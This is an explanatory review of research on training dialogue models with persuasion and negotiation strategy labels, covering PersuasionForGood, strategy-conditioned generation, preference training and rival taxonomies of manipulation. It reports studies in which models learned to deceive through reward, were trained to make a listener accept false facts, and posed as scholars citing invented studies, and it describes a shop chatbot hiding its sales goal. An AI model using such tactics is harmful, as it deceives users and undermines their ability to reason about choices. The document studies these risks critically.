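# The dual-use risk of teaching dialogue models explicit persuasion and negotiation strategies

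## What is a strategy label, and why is teaching one a dual-use question?

A dialogue model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that writes replies in a conversation. Researchers who want a model to persuade people or bargain with them often train it on conversations with strategy labels. A strategy label names the persuasion or bargaining tactic used in a turn of dialogue, such as "logical appeal" (giving reasons) or "anchoring" (opening with a number that pulls later offers towards it). The full list of labels in a scheme, with their definitions, is called a taxonomy. Most taxonomies borrow from social psychology and rhetoric, where scholars catalogued tactics long before researchers tried to teach them to machines.

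A technology is dual-use when it can be used for both helpful and harmful ends. A model that has learned to choose a tactic and carry it out could persuade someone to keep taking their medicine or to take out a ruinous loan. But once a tactic has a name, people can also look for it, forbid it or warn others about it.

Suppose a food bank volunteer tells a neighbour, "One pound buys three meals, so ten pounds buys thirty." An annotator, the person who labels the dialogue, would mark that sentence as a logical appeal. "I've put in ten pounds myself" would be labelled self-modeling, because the volunteer is offering her own behaviour as an example for him to copy. If she then asks, "Could you manage fifty pence?", intending to ask for more once he agrees, the label is foot-in-the-door.

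### A thousand conversations about a charity

Those three labels come from PersuasionForGood, a dataset that Wang, Shi and colleagues presented in *Persuasion for Good* (2019) and that researchers on persuasive dialogue still use. It holds 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The team randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. The persuader received tips on different strategies, with example sentences. The other person knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns each, both privately entered the amount they intended to give. A little over half of the people being persuaded gave something. The stakes were low, with an average donation of 35 cents.

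The team devised the labels afterwards, drawing on theories of persuasion and a first look at ten conversations. Four research assistants then coded ten conversations independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. After two more rounds of practice, their agreement on every category exceeded 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Between them they labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, because half of the turns contained several sentences with different meanings. Of the 4,313 persuader sentences in this set, 1,737 contain no strategy, and the rest fall under the ten strategies. Those without a strategy include greetings, thanks and requests for a donation, which the team did not count as a strategy because every conversation has to contain one.

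| Strategy label | What the persuader does | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence that a donation will do good | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a moving story, or stirs empathy, anger or guilt | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites credentials and the charity's record to earn trust | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a small donation first and a larger one later | 134 |
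| Self-modeling | Declares an intention to donate, as an example to follow | 150 |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience of giving, or of someone the charity helped | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate and how much | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the other person knows the charity | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the other person's opinions and expectations | 180 |
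| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the other person's own history with charity | 151 |

The last three are questions that persuade indirectly. They build rapport and bring out facts about the other person that the persuader can use in a later appeal.

The project's overall purpose was to fit the appeal to the person. Before the conversation, every participant filled in questionnaires on personality, moral values and decision-making style, which produced 23 scores per person. Wang and colleagues then looked for tactics that were associated with donations from particular kinds of people. Emotion appeals, for instance, had no significant link with donating overall but had a positive one among more extroverted people. The team warned against relying on these results, which came from 252 people, and a correlation cannot show that the tactic caused the donation. Still, they planned to build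 a system that would choose its tactics from a profile of the listener, which would be as useful to a fraudster as to a fundraiser.

The categories overlap. "Even five cents can help save children's life" is both a small request and a reason to grant it. The team's classifier, a neural network that predicted each sentence's label, was right 74.8% of the time and mistook some foot-in-the-door sentences for logical appeals. Labelling sentences by hand is slow, and *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) describes a re-annotation by three open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run.

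The ten labels are also hard to apply to other subjects. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Must Read*, a survey of more than 150 articles on computational persuasion, that a label like "donation information" fits only the task it came from. Other taxonomies range from eight strategies to forty techniques, and the field has no shared taxonomy.

### Rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

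The list of ten does not separate fair influence from unfair influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, provides useful definitions for doing so. It treats persuasion as the broad category, covering any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Whether that influence is fair depends on how it works.

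- Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the other person can examine and reject, with the persuader's goal in plain view.
- Manipulation is influence that works by getting round or weakening a person's ability to reason about the choice, for instance by exploiting a bias.
- Deception is a special case of manipulation, in which someone deliberately causes another person to hold a false belief.
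- Coercion forcibly cuts down the person's options, so it can succeed even when their reasoning stays intact.

The volunteer from the food bank could do any of these. When she says she has given ten pounds herself, she gives the neighbour a fact to weigh if it is true and deceives him if it is false, but the label is self-modeling either way. If she knows that he has just lost his mother and works on his guilt until he gives in to make it stop, she is manipulating him, even if everything she says is true. Standing in his doorway until he pays is coercion, which no label in PersuasionForGood covers.

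Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two ways manipulation does harm. They argue that the process is always harmful because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate, while the outcome is harmful only if the attempt works and the change goes against the person's interests. On this view, a failed attempt still counts as manipulation. By contrast, the definition of persuasion that Bozdag and colleagues take from the scholar O'Keefe covers only successful attempts that leave the target free to choose.

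The distinction also applies to measurement. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how far its listeners change their beliefs or behaviour. A model could score high on one and low on the other. Efficacy is also an imprecise measure of manipulation, because it rises when listeners are persuaded by good arguments as well as by bad ones.

### Why anyone wanted labels

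Researchers first taught models strategy labels because models without them gave in too easily. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which two people bargained over a set of items, and trained neural networks to imitate them. The networks wrote fluent English but negotiated badly, and the team described them as "overly willing to compromise". He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, found the same problem in haggling over second-hand goods, where a bot that had learned from words alone "easily agrees".

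A plausible explanation is that a network trained to predict the next human reply is rewarded for wording that resembles its data. Sellers often write "I can't go that low," and the network can learn that this reply is common without learning when refusing is wise, because the data doesn't include the seller's reason for refusing.

He and colleagues responded by splitting the job among three components. The first reduced each message to a bare move, so that "How about 150?" became a proposal with a price of 150. The second chose the next move, and the third put it into words. The second component had to choose among fewer than ten kinds of move, rather than thousands of words. These moves are plainer than persuasion tactics, but strategy labels work on the same principle of deciding what to do before writing the message. These systems bargained better than the ones that learned from words,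 even when both learned only by imitation. Three years later, Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) wrote in *DialoGraph* that dialogue agents were fluent but still "cannot reason strategically", and they trained a system to predict the next strategy from the sequence of earlier ones.

Those systems are small by present standards, but the problem persists in larger models, at least in bargaining, though the explanation for it has changed. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a Microsoft Research study that used GPT-5-family models for comparison, report that frontier models routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance. They attribute this to the training that makes assistants agreeable. Part of their remedy somewhat resembles labels. They trained a small model on written reasoning about the other side's wishes and likely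 next move, together with the action to take, and it did better in every negotiation setting they evaluated than a model trained on actions alone. This supports the idea that a model gains from seeing why a move fits, but it is weaker support for labels themselves, because a paragraph of reasoning contains far more than the name of a tactic. All of this evidence also concerns bargaining, where a price gives a clear score, so separate evidence is needed on whether naming tactics helps a model change a person's beliefs.

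### The two claims

The dual-use question comes down to two claims about what labels do, and both can be true at once.

The skill claim is that labels give a model a reusable ability to influence people, which can serve any goal. The design of He and colleagues partly supports this. They used the same component to produce the wording and trained the component that chose moves for three different goals: the best price for one side, an equal outcome for both, or the longest possible conversation. They presented this flexibility as an advantage, which it is for a developer. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines success in a similarly neutral way. It labels each of the persuader's turns with one of nine techniques and counts a turn as successful if the listener's desire shifts towards the target of the persuasion, whether or not that target is good for the listener.

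The visibility claim is that labels make influence visible, so people can check, limit or disclose it. He and colleagues also give an early argument for this claim, that developers who can read a system's moves can write rules for them. More generally, Bozdag and colleagues write that research on what makes a message persuasive helps to build both AI that persuades and AI that judges persuasion.

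People who build these systems tend to accept both claims. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) expanded the ten strategies of PersuasionForGood to 31, adding strategies such as "time pressure" and an appeal to scarcity. In their simulations, where a language model played the listener, the longer list was particularly effective on listeners who were initially unwilling to donate. The team called this a cause for concern and accepted that the same techniques could be used for manipulative marketing. They also argued that safety filters can act on explicit strategies, for instance by flagging "time pressure" when the system uses it on vulnerable people. They planned to build such a filter in later work.

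When Wang and colleagues introduced PersuasionForGood, they wrote in their ethical statement, "Persuasion is a double-edged sword and has been used for good or evil". They asked that developers choose an intention that benefits the listener before building the ability to persuade, that listeners know they are talking to a machine and can reach the humans behind it, that the use of personal data require active consent, and that someone monitor the conversations. These conditions are sensible, but they depend on whoever deploys the system to follow them. The team released the data and code publicly, so a developer with other intentions can train on the same 300 labelled conversations.

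A fair test of the skill claim must distinguish three practices. Naming a tactic in a prompt, which is all that Nozue and colleagues did, leaves the model unchanged. Training on labelled tactics changes the model. Rewarding a model for changing someone's mind or winning a better deal also changes it, and requires no labels. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues went on from imitation to rewarding their agents for what they won, and found that the agents had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design" and without being given a label for deception. So if a model trained on labelled conversations is manipulative, that does not by itself show that the labels are responsible. Testing this requires comparing it with a model trained on the same conversations, and with the same reward if there was one, but without the labels.

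The visibility claim has a different weakness. When a system chooses a strategy before writing, the label records that choice, but the reply may not match it. For example, a model can select "logical appeal" and then write a sentence around a statistic it made up.

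## How are strategy labels used to train a dialogue model?

Models trained on strategy labels usually choose a strategy and then put it into words, an approach called strategy-conditioned generation. The haggling bots of He and colleagues similarly chose a move before wording it. Because each reply in the training data is labeled with a strategy, a model can learn which strategy tends to come next and, separately, how people word each one.

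In probabilities:

p(reply | history) = Σ_z p(z | history) × p(reply | history, z)

The left side is the probability of a particular reply, given the conversation so far. On the right, z is a strategy label, and Σ_z adds up the results for every label in the taxonomy. The term p(z | history) is the probability of choosing strategy z next, and p(reply | history, z) is the probability of the reply given the conversation and that strategy.

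Suppose the food bank volunteer's neighbour says he would like to help once he has more money, and the taxonomy has only three labels. A model might give foot-in-the-door a probability of 0.5, an emotion appeal 0.3 and a logical appeal 0.2. The reply "Even the smallest amount would help" is a natural way to word foot-in-the-door, so say it has a probability of 0.02 under that label, and 0.004 and 0.001 under the other two. The total is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0114, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from foot-in-the-door. (These numbers are invented.)

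The equation is a rule of probability, so it holds for any model, even one trained without labels. Labels let a developer train, inspect and alter the two terms separately, for instance by setting one tactic's probability to zero. Systems with a planner usually don't compute the sum. They pick one label and write one reply for it, so a bad choice of label carries over into the reply.

### A label in front of the reply

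The simplest method puts the strategy's name into the text the model reads. Song and Wang (2024), in *Would You Like to Make a Donation?*, did this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the 300 labelled conversations of PersuasionForGood. GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Song and Wang added new ones to its vocabulary. Two of these mark who is speaking, and another two enclose the strategy's name, which comes before each persuader sentence that uses a strategy.

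They then fine-tuned GPT-2, continuing its training on the new data, to predict only the persuader's words from the earlier conversation and the filled slot. Because the strategy name always comes just before the sentence, the model learns what tends to follow each name, such as "emotion-appeal" or "foot-in-the-door". This trains the wording, which is the second term of the equation, but something else still has to choose the label.

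In *SAD*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on far more data and included the strategy labels in the input. Their 392,822 examples come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Annotators with debating experience marked each contribution with whichever of five strategies it used: question, causality, example, analogy and statement. The model receives the topic, the discussion so far, the side it must take and the strategies to use, then writes the next argument. The labels describe the form of an argument, and none names a pressure tactic such as flattery or scarcity, although someone using the example strategy can make up the example.

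### A planner and a generator

To choose the next strategy label by itself, a system needs a component called a planner. Bargaining researchers had built one by 2020. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes how Zhou and colleagues first trained a model to predict the strategies in the next message, then had a generator write the message from that prediction and the conversation.

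Song and Wang's system works the same way for charity. In one of their examples from PersuasionForGood, a person would like to help, but only once their finances are more stable. The system would handle that turn as follows.

1. The planner converts the person's latest message into a list of numbers using BERT, a language model that encodes text rather than writing it. It does the same for the earlier conversation. A third list stands for the turn number, because persuaders use different tactics early and late.
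2. A small neural network takes the three lists together and gives each strategy a probability. Suppose foot-in-the-door comes out highest.
3. The system writes "foot-in-the-door" into the slot after the conversation so far.
4. GPT-2 continues the text from there. The human persuader in the dataset replied, "I understand but even the smallest amount would be a BIG help," and the generator has learned from sentences like it.

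Song and Wang trained the planner to predict the label that annotators had given each persuader turn. On new conversations, it was right 46.4% of the time. Random guessing among ten strategies would be right 10% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because credibility appeals alone make up 30% of the persuader sentences that carry a strategy. A planner that always chose them would already do fairly well.

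The generator also needs training. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for conversations about insurance, alternates between training a selector, which decides which of several expert modules to consult, and a generator, which turns their output into a reply. When the researchers trained only the selector, results dropped substantially on every measure. These measures are automatic scores of the text, so they show that the quality of the text fell but not whether the replies became less persuasive.

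A planner can also work without any training. Ma and colleagues keep a store of 1,564 labelled moments from 404 conversations. At each turn, an off-the-shelf model summarises the situation, estimates whether the listener is unwilling, hesitant or willing, and describes the belief behind that attitude. The program finds the ten most similar moments in the store and counts which strategies the persuaders used there. It then combines these counts with the model's own prediction, giving the counts a weight of 70%, and picks the strategy with the highest total.

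With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, this method picked the annotated strategy in 39.8% of turns, compared with 21.4% when the model chose alone. Accuracy was highest when the stored examples had most of the weight, which suggests that the model alone is poor at predicting what a persuader does next. The method uses prompting rather than training, so Qwen3-8B itself is unchanged once the stored examples are removed.

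### Writing the reasoning out

A label names a tactic without giving the reason for it. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, trained a model called PersuGPT to write a short rationale, hidden from the listener, before each reply. In one of their examples, Mike is wondering about a home security system but thinks it may be expensive and complicated. The rationale describes Mike as interested and contains a plan to explain the smart features and ease of use, which the reply follows.

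GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, generated all of the training data. It produced 13,000 situations across about 35 areas of daily life, a list of strategies for each situation, and then 76,000 conversations with a rationale at every turn. When asked to play the characters, GPT-4 sometimes broke role. Told to be a rebellious daughter, for instance, it might reply that it was an AI assistant and had no conflicts with anyone. The team instead asked it to write a story about the conversation, and their annotators judged 96 of 100 sampled conversations natural and faithful to the situation, up from 84 with role-play.

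The team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on these conversations. Given a situation, the model first lists candidate strategies. At each turn, it then writes a rationale that picks one, followed by the reply. In the equation, z is now free text instead of an entry from a fixed list.

This lets the model fit its tactic closely to the situation, but it makes the taxonomy hard to manage. GPT-4 produced 229,598 different strategies, of which 222,298 occur fewer than ten times. Some are as specific as "highlight Python demand". A developer can decide which of the ten PersuasionForGood strategies to allow, but can't realistically do the same for 229,598. The team used ChatGPT to check whether the replies matched the stated strategies, and it rated 99.1% of 600 sampled pairs as consistent. Because both models come from OpenAI, this is weaker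 evidence than a human check would be.

Researchers have continued to train models on rationales since then. Hua and colleagues, for instance, trained a bargaining model this way. Even so, Bozdag and colleagues describe fine-tuning for persuasion as relatively underexplored, and there are few careful comparisons.

### Teaching a model which tactic works

All of the training above is imitation, and a model that imitates will copy a persuader's bad choices along with the good ones. Preference training gives it two replies to the same situation and makes the better one more likely. The usual method in this work is direct preference optimization (DPO). Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, write its objective in a simplified form:

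loss = −log σ(β × log[p(better reply) / p(worse reply)])

Training tries to make the loss small. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts to a given difference. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one. (The full method also measures both probabilities against those of the original model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far.)

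What the model learns then depends on who judges its replies. For PersuGPT, Jin and colleagues trained a second model to play the listener. PersuGPT wrote two candidate replies, and the two models continued the conversation for several turns from each. GPT-4 compared the two continuations after every turn on qualities such as relevance, emotion and persuasiveness, and earlier turns counted for more. Human labellers agreed with GPT-4's choice in 85 of 100 pairs. The reward is therefore based on GPT-4's opinion of how conversations with a simulated listener went.

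Ju and colleagues used a listener's answers to teach a persuader model which of eleven tactics suits which topic. The tactics included flattery, scarcity, appeals to authority, repetition and the "fluency effect", the tendency to believe statements that are easy to take in. The persuader had to make the listener accept a false fact, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. The listener was another language model, and in the tests of individual tactics it was the same model as the persuader. Some of the messages were fabrications. In one, GPT-4o posed as a recognised scholar and cited a study from a journal of cultural studies to support the false claim about Roth.

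The first experiments named tactics in the prompt, with no training. Naming some tactics helped a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B got its false fact accepted 29.0% of the time with no tactic named and 41.6% when told to use scarcity. For Qwen 2.5 7B, naming repetition raised the acceptance rate from 44.4% to 55.3%.

The team then sorted the 1,919 test facts into four domains: people, places, culture and life. No single tactic did best in all four domains for any of the three open-weight models. With Llama, fluency did best on facts about people and scarcity did best on the rest. With Falcon 3 7B, a different tactic did best in each domain. With GPT-4o, however, fluency did best in all four, though by less than one percentage point in the life domain.

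In all four models, flattery did worse overall than naming no tactic. The gap was large for GPT-4o, whose success on facts about people fell from 23.5% to 8.0%. It was small for Falcon, and flattery did slightly better on that model's life facts.

Since no tactic was best everywhere, Ju and colleagues trained the three open-weight models to adapt their tactics. For each of 3,000 further facts, the model wrote messages using different tactics. The team sampled five pairs of messages per fact, each with one that had convinced the listener of the false fact and one that had not, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They left out facts on which every tactic had worked or every tactic had failed.

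| Model | No tactic named: before and after training | Told to flatter: before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.97% → 30.22% | 20.84% → 33.51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.35% → 40.75% | 34.13% → 32.57% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.06% → 69.62% | 65.50% → 67.48% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that the training significantly improves persuasion, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. A model that had learned to choose tactics well for itself should improve when no tactic is named. In that condition, two models gained less than two points and Qwen lost 3.6. With named tactics, Llama improved under all eleven and Falcon under ten, but Qwen got worse under seven.

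The models' tactics changed somewhat after training. According to GPT-4o's classification of the messages, Falcon used flattery in 566 of the 1,919 cases before training and 343 after, and used framing and other tactics more. Llama hardly changed, relying on the quality of its arguments in 1,357 cases before and 1,295 after.

An instruction to flatter made Llama less persuasive before training, but afterwards the same instruction made it more persuasive than having no tactic named. Ju and colleagues suggest that the trained model mixes in strengths from other tactics. If so, the label "flattery" describes the model's messages less accurately after training, and much of their success may come from those other tactics.

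This experiment also combines two of the practices that a test of the skill claim has to separate. The named tactics supply varied attempts, and an outcome-only reward, the listener's change of mind, determines which attempts the model learns from. A model trained on equally varied messages without tactic names might have improved just as much, and comparing the model before and after training cannot rule this out.

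### What do the labels add?

Testing the skill claim requires comparing models trained on the same conversations with and without labels, and three of these studies come close to doing so. The table shows GPT-2 as trained by Song and Wang, Llama 2 as trained by Jin and colleagues, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as trained by Liu and colleagues, who used DPO for the versions shown.

| Model and training data | Judge and measure | Without labels | With labels |
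| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, charity conversations | Automatic: word overlap with the human reply (BLEU-4) | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| GPT-2, charity conversations | Automatic: donation predicted by a neural network | $0.195 | $0.228 |
| Llama 2, conversations written by GPT-4 | ChatGPT: share of comparisons won | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2, conversations written by GPT-4 | Three people: quality from 1 to 5 | 4.19 | 4.22 |
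| Llama 2, charity conversations | ChatGPT: share of comparisons won | 46.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 2, charity conversations | People: quality from 1 to 5 | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reddit arguments | Five people: persuasiveness from 1 to 3 | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reddit arguments | GPT-4.1: persuasiveness score | 2.77 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3 8B, Reddit arguments | Five people: persuasiveness from 1 to 3 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
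| Qwen3 8B, Reddit arguments | GPT-4.1: persuasiveness score | 3.88 | 3.97 |

Every row favours the labels, but most of the differences are small, and some of the measures are poor.

The predicted donations are the weakest evidence. No one donated money in this test, and Song and Wang instead trained a neural network to estimate, from the persuader's side of a conversation, how much the other person had given. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.31 with the real amounts. Its mean squared error was 0.1761, while the variance of the donations was 0.1663, so guessing the average donation every time would have been at least as accurate. A predicted gain of three cents therefore means very little. The higher word overlap is more believable, but it shows only that the replies came closer to what one human persuader wrote.

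Preference training improved PersuGPT far more than the rationales did. Adding rationales to the fine-tuning raised the share of comparisons won by 1.1 percentage points, and the preference training that followed raised it by another 12.6, to 60.4%. Human ratings rose from 4.19 to 4.22 with rationales and then to 4.35 with preference training. Jin and colleagues see the first step as validating their rationales, which seems a generous reading of a 0.03-point gain on a five-point scale. The preference training may have worked so well because the model could already reason about tactics, but they did not report results on these conversations for a model with preference training and no rationales.

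ChatGPT's verdicts may also depend on style. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned PersuGPT on increasing amounts of the real charity conversations, its share of wins fell from 82.2% to 55.0%. They suggest that the model may have lost some of its general persuasive ability, or that ChatGPT may have rated PersuGPT's earlier style more highly.

The team also used the charity conversations to compare human labels with labels assigned by a classifier. Llama 2's human rating was 3.29 without labels, 3.43 with human labels and 3.28 with the classifier's. When the team started from PersuGPT instead, the rating was 3.45 without labels, 3.50 with human labels and 3.57 with the classifier's. One likely reason is that PersuGPT had already been trained on the classifier's label vocabulary, since both learned from the same GPT-4 conversations.

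Qwen3 has the largest gain in the table, but training on labels may explain only part of it, because the model trained with labels was also told at test time which strategies to use. Liu and colleagues also tested the untrained models with and without strategies named in the prompt, and naming them raised the human ratings by 0.13 for each model. After training, the gap between the versions with and without labels was 0.17 for Llama 3.1 and 0.41 for Qwen3. If the prompt still accounts for 0.13 of each gap, training on labels added about 0.04 for Llama 3.1 and 0.28 for Qwen3. The ratings cover only 100 examples, so 0.04 could easily be noise. The Qwen3 figure is the best evidence so far that training on labels has an effect beyond that of naming strategies in the prompt.

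GPT-4.1's ratings showed much less difference between models trained with and without labels. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary imitation training instead of DPO, GPT-4.1's persuasiveness scores were 2.30 without labels and 2.31 with them for Llama 3.1, and 3.04 both ways for Qwen3. GPT-4.1 also rated both models as less persuasive after they were trained to imitate Reddit arguments than before, with Qwen3 falling from 3.85 to 3.04 in the version without labels. DPO returned Qwen3's score to roughly its starting level. The human raters, by contrast, found both DPO models clearly more persuasive than the untrained ones. Liu and colleagues also trained an evaluator on the number of likes each argument had received, and it gave the labelled versions slightly higher scores throughout.

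### Matching a tactic and moving a person

Papers on planners often report a strategy-match score, which is how often the planner picks the label that annotators gave to the human persuader's next turn. A better score does not necessarily mean a better persuader, because it measures agreement with what the human persuader did, and that person may have failed. Just under half of the people being persuaded in PersuasionForGood gave nothing, so a planner that matched the human persuaders perfectly would reproduce many unsuccessful attempts.

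A model that matches the annotated strategy more often is not necessarily a better persuader, as Ma and colleagues' results illustrate. GPT-5 matched the annotated strategy in 22.8% of turns, compared with 39.8% for Qwen3-8B with its store of examples. But 29.7% of all the strategy labels in that dataset are "expression of views", which covers stating an opinion without necessarily giving reasons. If the test conversations resemble the rest, a program that answered "expression of views" every time would beat GPT-5 without being more persuasive. Song and Wang argue, in defence of their own planner, that several tactics may suit the same moment, so disagreeing with the annotators is not necessarily a mistake.

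The labels are also uncertain. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, the three language models that relabelled the charity conversations agreed only moderately on the detailed strategies, with scores between 0.38 and 0.54 on kappa, a measure much like Krippendorff's alpha. None of the study's statistical models explained more than 8% of the variation in outcomes, and their findings were correlational. One of the more stable findings was that appeals to guilt backfired, and a planner that copies human persuaders will copy those appeals too.

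Another limitation is that the human ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Liu and colleagues asked graduate students to rate whether an argument would influence its audience, but did not measure the students' own opinions before and after. Jin and colleagues' annotators also graded replies to someone else. People can rate an argument highly without changing their views, or be persuaded by one they would rate poorly. Of the studies that trained a model, only Ju and colleagues' checked whether the listener changed its answer, and that listener was a language model deciding whether to accept a false fact. Flattery failed to persuade it, but that is poor evidence that flattery would fail on a lonely person who has been talking to the same chatbot for months.

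## When does a labelled tactic count as manipulation?

A planner picks "scarcity" in the same way that it picks "logical appeal", so nothing in the training methods above restricts a model to fair tactics. A developer who wants that restriction needs a taxonomy that separates fair tactics from unfair ones. Several research teams have published lists that might work, but the teams disagree about some of the most familiar tactics.

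Two teams try to classify every tactic. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) classifies 31 strategies as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones either distort the facts, as false promises do, or coerce, as threats do. *SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) has a shorter list of four kinds of rational persuasion and six of manipulation.

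The other schemes have narrower aims. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 unethical strategies and no ethical ones for PersuSafety, its test of how models behave as persuaders. (This is not the team that trained models on Reddit arguments.) *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) maps mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion. The map includes politeness, so a listed mechanism is a risk factor but not necessarily manipulative. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* groups its 41 strategies by how they work and occasionally notes which are manipulative or coercive.

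| Tactic | Wei's 42 strategies | The 41-strategy list | SafePersuasion | PersuSafety | El-Sayed's map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal to guilt | Aligned | "Psychologically manipulative", but grouped with moral appeals | Manipulation | Unethical | Manipulative |
| Appeal to fear | Aligned | Grouped with emotional appeals | Manipulation | Unethical if it exaggerates the threat | Manipulative |
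| Scarcity or time pressure | Aligned | "Overtly coercive" | Manipulation | Unethical if false | Not listed |
| Citing an authority | Aligned | Grouped with expertise | Manipulation | Unethical if the speaker fakes expertise | Deceptive if the authority is false |
| Pointing to what others do | Aligned | Grouped with social influence | Manipulation | Not listed | Manipulative if it presses the person to conform |

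Kong and colleagues classify scarcity as manipulation and Wei and colleagues do not, though they define the tactic in almost the same words. Wei and colleagues define it as "Creating a sense of shortage to increase demand or pressure", and Kong and colleagues add a sentence about urgency. Both teams drew on an earlier taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues (2024). They disagree because they use different tests for manipulation. For Kong and colleagues, a tactic is manipulation if it relies on a mental shortcut or bias, and scarcity does. Wei and colleagues look for distortion or coercion, and a real shortage involves neither.

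Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion as maximizing the belief shift, μ_T − μ_0, while keeping an alignment score L at or above a chosen level L_0. Here μ_0 is the listener's belief before the conversation and μ_T is the belief after the last round. L comes from the taxonomy, so a conversation built entirely on guilt and time pressure would count as fully aligned.

### Where the two full lists go wrong

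Some of Wei and colleagues' classifications are hard to reconcile with the definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. They class priming as aligned, although they describe it as the subtle and often unconscious activation of thoughts or behaviour. They also class as aligned presenting information that confirms what the listener already believes. But they class telling the listener directly what to conclude as "belief coercion", a misaligned strategy. One of their examples, "I urge you to update your belief", may be overbearing, but it hides nothing and the listener can refuse.

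The setting explains part of this. In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, one model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and another plays the juror. Zeng and colleagues' list had an entry for exploiting a person's vulnerabilities or insecurities. Wei and colleagues replaced that entry with three strategies that suit a courtroom: dictating the juror's belief, posing as an official, and misstating the rules of the deliberation. None of their definitions mentions the listener's weaknesses. A simulated juror may have few weaknesses to exploit, but a developer who borrowed the list for a companion chatbot would have no label for exploiting a user's grief. Wei and colleagues don't claim their list is exhaustive.

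Kong and colleagues err in the other direction, by counting too much as manipulation. They labelled 1,887 comments from ChangeMyView, and some of their published examples of manipulation could be ordinary statements of fact. One commenter writes that most young women in Germany shave and that those who don't are often ridiculed. The team labels this "social conformity", though it may be an accurate report. Another writes that people come out, apparently from prison, with no job or home, which makes them more likely to harm themselves or society. The team labels this "othering", but someone could make the same point to argue for more help for former prisoners. The annotators judged each comment without the rest of its conversation, so they often couldn't tell whether it was manipulative.

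The same scheme leaves out misinformation. A made-up statistic could therefore count as "empirical evidence", a form of rational persuasion, while a true statement that tickets are running out would count as manipulation.

PersuSafety avoids this problem by including the judgement of unfairness in its labels. It lists "false scarcity" rather than scarcity, and its definition of fear-mongering requires an exaggerated threat. These labels do separate unfair tactics from fair ones, but the person applying them, rather than the person who wrote the taxonomy, must answer the hard question of whether a shortage is false or a threat exaggerated.

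Researchers can check a persuader's claims against the facts because they control the experiment. For PersuSafety, Liu and colleagues tell the judge, another language model, the true situation behind each conversation, such as the real quality of the product on sale. Wei and colleagues give the prosecutor a fixed set of evidence and count any claim about the evidence that goes beyond it as fabricated. Someone auditing a real sales conversation usually has only the transcript, without this background information.

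### "Only two left"

Suppose Ines asks a shop's chatbot about a refurbished laptop, and it replies, "Only two left." The label "scarcity" fits this message whatever the circumstances, but whether the message is fair depends on several things outside it.

The most obvious test is whether the chatbot's claim that only two are left is true. If the shop has two and expects no more, Ines has learned something useful about how long she can wait. If it has forty, the chatbot is deceiving her. If it has two on the shelf and forty arriving tomorrow, the claim is accurate but likely to leave her with a false belief. An auditor would need the stock records and the delivery schedule to judge it.

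Now suppose the shortage is real. Ines knows that shops want to sell things and can allow for that. But the shop may have told the chatbot to pose as a neutral adviser and clear this model before a better one arrives next week at the same price. She would then take "only two left" as friendly advice, when its purpose is to stop her from waiting. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) treats this kind of concealment as a central feature of manipulation. The system is working towards a goal that the person hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Evidence of that goal is in the chatbot's instructions and may not appear in the conversation at all.

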